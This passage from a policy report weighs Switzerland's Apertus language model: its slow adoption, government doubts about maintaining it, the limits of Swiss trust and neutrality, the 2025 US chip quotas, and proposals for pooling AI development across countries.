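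Swiss industry has mostly waited to adopt Apertus. When it launched, the Swiss Bankers Association saw "great long-term potential", but UBS, the largest bank, was already working with OpenAI and Microsoft. Adam Gontarz of Swissmem, the machine-building industry association, said that international products may sometimes be the most effective choice, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*. Liip has not used Apertus for any client.

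Early users also found plain errors. The journalist François Pilet mocked the model for telling him that Chillon Castle, which stands on the shore of Lake Geneva, began as a fortified village in the middle of the lake. Herzog (2025) reports in *Apertus* that Pilet called the project a ten-million-franc "modern art performance". Antoine Bosselut, another of the project's leaders, replied that the team had done most of the work and that others could now build on the model. His answer is fair for translation, where the facts are in the document, but weaker for a chatbot, even one that looks things up, because Liip still finds that Apertus too often adds claims its sources do not support.

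### The Chancellery's objection

The federal government could do more for Apertus than any other customer, but it relies on Microsoft. It planned to spend CHF 140 million over two years on renewing Microsoft licences, more than the combined cost of Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative's grant, because it considered changing suppliers too risky and costly. Apertus could not have replaced Outlook or Word, so the decision was not a judgment on the model. The government is also testing an alternative to Microsoft. According to TechSpot, it will install openDesk, a German open-source office package, on 3,000 machines for CHF 9 million, though staff will keep Microsoft 365 alongside it.

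In November 2025 a spokesperson for the Federal Chancellery told Swissinfo that open-source models such as Apertus offer no additional stability, because a worldwide community maintains them voluntarily and no single company or institution is responsible for them. This is wrong about Apertus. The EPFL AI Center's launch announcement, *Apertus*, promised regular updates from a publicly funded team of engineers and researchers at CSCS, ETH and EPFL. All 23 members of the core team for version 1.5 belong to ETH or EPFL. By July 2026 the Chancellery was making a narrower point in Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland work without Microsoft?*, that some open-source projects, especially volunteer ones, may not last.

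A better version of the objection is that universities are not built to maintain products. Of the 17 people in the core team for version 1.0, only six were in the core team for version 1.5, and nine do not appear among its authors. The three leaders stayed. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that looking after a model for public use involves much work that brings no publications and does not help anyone get tenure. A new cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility, may take over some of this work. Nicola Marangoni, head of IT at the Italian-language public broadcaster, said that customers can call Microsoft about a problem with its products, but have to understand a problem with open source themselves first. Companies such as Artificialy and Swisscom can provide support for Apertus, and if this is what Ilic means by an ecosystem, it would answer much of the Chancellery's worry.

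The team plans Apertus 2.0 for 2027, under its current grant, which ends in 2028. If nothing replaced the grant, existing copies would keep working, and Ticino could translate with the same model for years. But nobody would be obliged to fix faults, and users who need current knowledge or better reasoning would soon want another model. Another group with enough computing power could legally continue the work from the published data and code. An update like version 1.5 needs far less computing power than a new model.

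Users could also switch to another model. Ticino's supplier replaced Mixtral with Apertus in an existing tool and could replace Apertus too. An end to the funding would therefore hurt users less than the Chancellery's objection implies, but only while companies abroad keep publishing good open-weight models. If those companies stopped, as they are free to do, a country that had let its training team disperse would have to assemble a new one before it could build a replacement.

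## Switzerland as a trusted and neutral location for European AI

Switzerland could also be a place where other countries build, run or check AI. Supporters of this idea usually argue that people trust the country and that it is neutral. Ilic has cited trust but apparently never neutrality.

In his 2020 interview with SwissCore, Ilic said Switzerland could contribute a lot because it has a reputation for a high level of trust and has many small and medium-sized firms, though it is sometimes too hesitant about new technology. He told Swissinfo that his centre wanted to be "a pioneer of trustworthy and inclusive AI", by which he meant involving different groups equally and respecting individual rights. In that interview he used the word "neutral" only to say that technology is not neutral. In 2024 he served on the Anticipation Committee of GESDA, the Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy,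 so he has had the opportunity to make the neutrality argument. His wish to shape AI by European values is also hard to reconcile with an offer to serve every side equally.

Swiss institutions have the bigger ambition. The EPFL AI Center announced in March 2024 that the Swiss AI Initiative would make Switzerland "a leading global hub" for transparent and reliable AI. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs goes further and says in *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the country is already such a hub, though the page was written to promote Switzerland.

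### Why trust and neutrality are separate claims

Developers earn trust through how they build a model, for instance by publishing the training data so that outsiders can check it. They can do that in any country, and the American developers of OLMo already publish theirs. Location matters more for running a model, because local courts and data protection law apply. But an American company's data centre in Zurich is only partly under Swiss control, since the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that such companies hold abroad.

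Neutrality is a matter of foreign policy. The law of neutrality forbids Switzerland to take part in wars between other states or give military support to the warring parties, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Neutrality and security policy* (2026). The law sets no standard for civilian AI. A country could build a transparent or a secretive model whether it is neutral or a NATO member.

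Both claims support the idea of Switzerland as a referee. Jovan Kurbalija, who heads the Geneva-based DiploFoundation, raises the possibility of an international verifier that certifies AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026*. A verifier would need technical skill, and rival powers would have to believe that it favours neither of them. In an early 2025 interview, Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, suggested a centre for trust in digital technology (Ibrahim, in *China-US rivalry over artificial intelligence*). He thought Switzerland a natural host because it is neutral and already houses UN bodies. It also has a Digital Trust Label, which verifies whether digital services are trustworthy. But he named Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as competitors, and neither is neutral in the Swiss sense.

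Geneva will host the next global AI summit in 2027. Hosting helps the city's standing, but it is weak evidence that neutrality is valuable, because Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the earlier summits.

### What neutrality was worth in January 2025

Switzerland's reputation did not earn it an exemption from the American chip export rule of January 2025, which placed it in a second tier of countries subject to a quota. Swissinfo reported that economics minister Guy Parmelin said the categories were difficult to understand and asked whether the reason was security or a wish to slow Swiss development.

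The quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of processing performance, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at CH++'s conversion rate. Swissinfo gives 16,500 chips for the whole period, but in the original source, CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential*, that is the number per year. If the 20 largest companies had together bought 10,000 a year, as CH++ imagined, about 20,000 chips rather than 6,600 would have remained for everybody else over the three years, nearly twice as many as Alps has.

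The quota would still have seriously limited the growth Ilic expects. Because the rule counted performance, faster chips would have used up the quota sooner. Twenty times the computing power of Alps equals about 215,000 H100s, but ten years of quotas at the same rate would have allowed about 166,000 for the whole country.

Chakravorti thought Switzerland was put in the second tier because of its neutrality. He said the US had favoured countries aligned with its interests and saw Switzerland, which is outside NATO, as one that "could be equally friendly to the US as to China". He compared it with India, which he thought had lost out because of its ties with Russia.

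The list of exempt countries only partly supports him. Ireland, which is neutral and outside NATO, was exempt, but NATO members Poland and Portugal were not. Seventeen of the 27 EU members were in the second tier with Switzerland, so CH++ was wrong that almost all other European countries were exempt. Neutrality may have counted against Switzerland, but it cannot be the whole explanation, and joining NATO would not have guaranteed an exemption.

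CH++ appealed to Switzerland's long record as a trusted partner of the US, but that record had evidently not been enough. The rule did allow a much larger allocation, up to about 320,000 H100s by 2027, for applicants that met strict security requirements. American officials would therefore have given more weight to security they could check than to a general reputation for trustworthiness.

After the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, the older American controls from 2022 and 2023 remained. They mainly target China and countries under American arms embargoes, and they set no quota for Switzerland. But the United States can change its export rules without Swiss consent, and no other country comes close to making equivalent chips, so a Swiss data centre that wants to serve both sides still depends on one of them for its hardware. In September 2026, during a national debate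 on neutrality, Ibrahim (2026) asked in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral* whether a country that depends on American and Chinese technology can still be neutral.

### A draw for companies, and a handicap

The July 2026 article *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* (Zhang, 2026) described Switzerland as a rising centre for AI with a high density of researchers and companies. According to its Arabic edition, developers from Google and Anthropic to small start-ups are keen on the country, despite fears that military neutrality restricts access to lucrative defence markets abroad.

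Because of Swiss neutrality, a start-up that makes AI for drones or battlefield intelligence may be unable to sell to a country at war, when demand is highest. It is much less clear that neutrality attracts companies to Switzerland. Google and Anthropic also have offices in London, the capital of a NATO member, and the graduates of ETH Zurich and EPFL are reason enough to open one in Zurich. Neither effect has much to do with Apertus or public research, but a country that wants its own AI companies has to care about the markets they lose because of neutrality.

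### ICAIN

The Swiss government has tried to put the hub idea into practice with the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). The network connects CSCS, ETH Zurich and EPFL with international partners so that governments, international organisations and researchers elsewhere can build and run AI "on their own terms". The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs presents it as a way to promote trusted, sovereign AI.

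This is an unusual use of the word "sovereign", since a country that borrows time on Alps depends on Switzerland. It makes sense if the country trains a model there and then runs it at home, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Switzerland would then be a temporary supplier whose withdrawal would do limited damage.

The department names the three Swiss institutions but none of the foreign partners, and it lists no completed projects or hours of computing time. ICAIN is therefore better evidence of what the government wants than of what a Swiss hub can deliver. Because Alps is already full, each hour that goes to a partner abroad is one that a Swiss researcher cannot use. If the US set conditions on who may use Nvidia chips, ICAIN's foreign users would probably be the first affected.

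### Ilic on European cooperation

Ilic has taken part in at least two discussions about AI in Europe, but there is no written record of his views from either. The first was at a summit in Munich on 7 September 2023, organised by the conference company DLD. He appeared with Daniel Gillblad of AI Sweden and Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, among others. DLD's page *The European AI Ecosystem* (2023) has a video but no transcript.

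The second was in Paris on 11 February 2025, during the French government's AI Action Summit. According to the Public AI Network's *Public AI Congress* (2025), builders of public AI systems from Sweden, Germany, Spain, Finland and Switzerland were to present their work and then discuss what they could build together. No published account seems to report what Ilic said.

Several people who shared these platforms with him later proposed that countries pool their efforts. Miailhe co-wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) with many others. Joshua Tan and Brandon Jackson of Metagov, a research group on digital governance, spoke in Paris and published their "Airbus for AI" plan six months later. Ilic may agree with them, but appearing on the same programme does not show that he does. His closest statement to these proposals is from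 2020, when he told SwissCore that his centre "invites others" and tries to bring different initiatives together. He was talking about research, and joint research commits a country to much less than a joint company would.

### Two ways to pool

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ten countries, including Switzerland, and other middle powers merge their existing programmes into a Public AI Company. The proposal follows the example of Airbus, which European governments created when none of their national manufacturers could compete with Boeing alone. The Public AI Company would train the large base models and sell access to them under one brand. A national body in each country would adapt the models to its language and culture and run them in local data centres.

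They classify the Swiss AI Initiative as good for sovereignty and public value but not competitive with the leading companies, apart from "a bit of traction in public sector use". Its test results and the translation project in Ticino support this assessment. The initiative is also their suggested launch partner. The first step would take ten people, three months and about 100,000 GPU hours, roughly a thousandth of what Alps can supply in a year.

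The main expense would come later, since Tan and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs $2 billion. An equal split among the ten countries they name would be $200 million each, well above the CHF 120 million that Switzerland has committed to Alps and the initiative's grant. If the countries paid in proportion to GDP, Switzerland's share would be roughly $80 million, which is affordable once but harder to repeat for every new model. Unlike an airliner, which can sell for decades, a language model is usually out of date within a year or two.

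David Shrier and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London propose a looser arrangement. Shrier called the first version a "Federation of GPTs" in *Building the Future Federation*. Under that plan, several nations would share the resources needed to build models, with help from private companies, and governments would decide on values and protections. By November 2025, according to Swissinfo, Shrier and Faisal were describing a network of national AI systems that share data, infrastructure and research. ETH Zurich is linked to this work through Ayisha Piotti, who co-wrote *Considerations regarding Sovereign AI and National AI Policy* (2025) with Shrier and others.

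Shrier argues for sharing mainly because of cost. He estimated that training a state-of-the-art system can cost up to $1 billion, and that serving even a modest-sized population can cost another billion a year. Switzerland spends less on Apertus because it has settled for a weaker model. His figures therefore apply to competing with the leaders, and a country that only wants a safe translator for its officials can spend far less.

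| | National effort | Airbus for AI | Federation of sovereign AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the models | ETH Zurich and EPFL | One company for all members | National programmes that share resources |
| Who decides on their values | The Swiss team | National bodies, when they adapt the joint models | Governments |
| What happens to Apertus | It continues as now | Joint models probably replace it | It continues as one member's model |
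| Main weakness | Too small to compete with the leaders | Members may put national interests before the product | Members may duplicate work or disagree |

Switzerland would give up less in the federation, since the Apertus team could join and keep its own model. The federation would probably also save less money than the company, because its members would share data and advice but still train their own models instead of jointly paying for one. The company has the better economic case but needs governments to give up more control. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing the European cloud project Gaia-X as a warning of how politics can harm a joint venture, and advise starting with four laboratories instead of twenty.

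Neither plan would close the gap with the US. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are expected to invest over $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come near that. It recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than price. Confidential government translation is one such use, so Switzerland's small programme may already be closer to a sensible joint strategy than a ten-country attempt to catch up with OpenAI.

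### What Switzerland could bring, and what it could not decide

Switzerland would bring a large public computer and a team that has trained a model from scratch. The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility already offers Apertus to users worldwide over the web, according to the Dhaka Courier. Geneva has long hosted joint institutions, including the physics laboratory CERN, though a headquarters there would add little computing power.

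Switzerland's influence would depend on who ran the project. It has no vote on the EU's AI Act, which applies to any model offered in the EU, or on the budget for the EU's planned AI gigafactories. It even lost its full role in LUMI, which it had helped pay for, after the dispute with the EU. It could, however, join the Public AI Company as an equal, alongside proposed members such as Canada and Japan. But it could not insist that training stay in Lugano, because Tan and colleagues want no permanent national quotas for contributions.

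A joint project would also have to settle whether armies may use its models. Some members would probably want to allow this, since Tan and colleagues give national security as one reason for avoiding imported AI. Switzerland could publish a model for everyone on the same terms, as it does with Apertus, without obviously favouring a side. Staying neutral would be harder if it part-owned a company that sold military services to a partner at war, so it would need an exemption or a veto before it joined.
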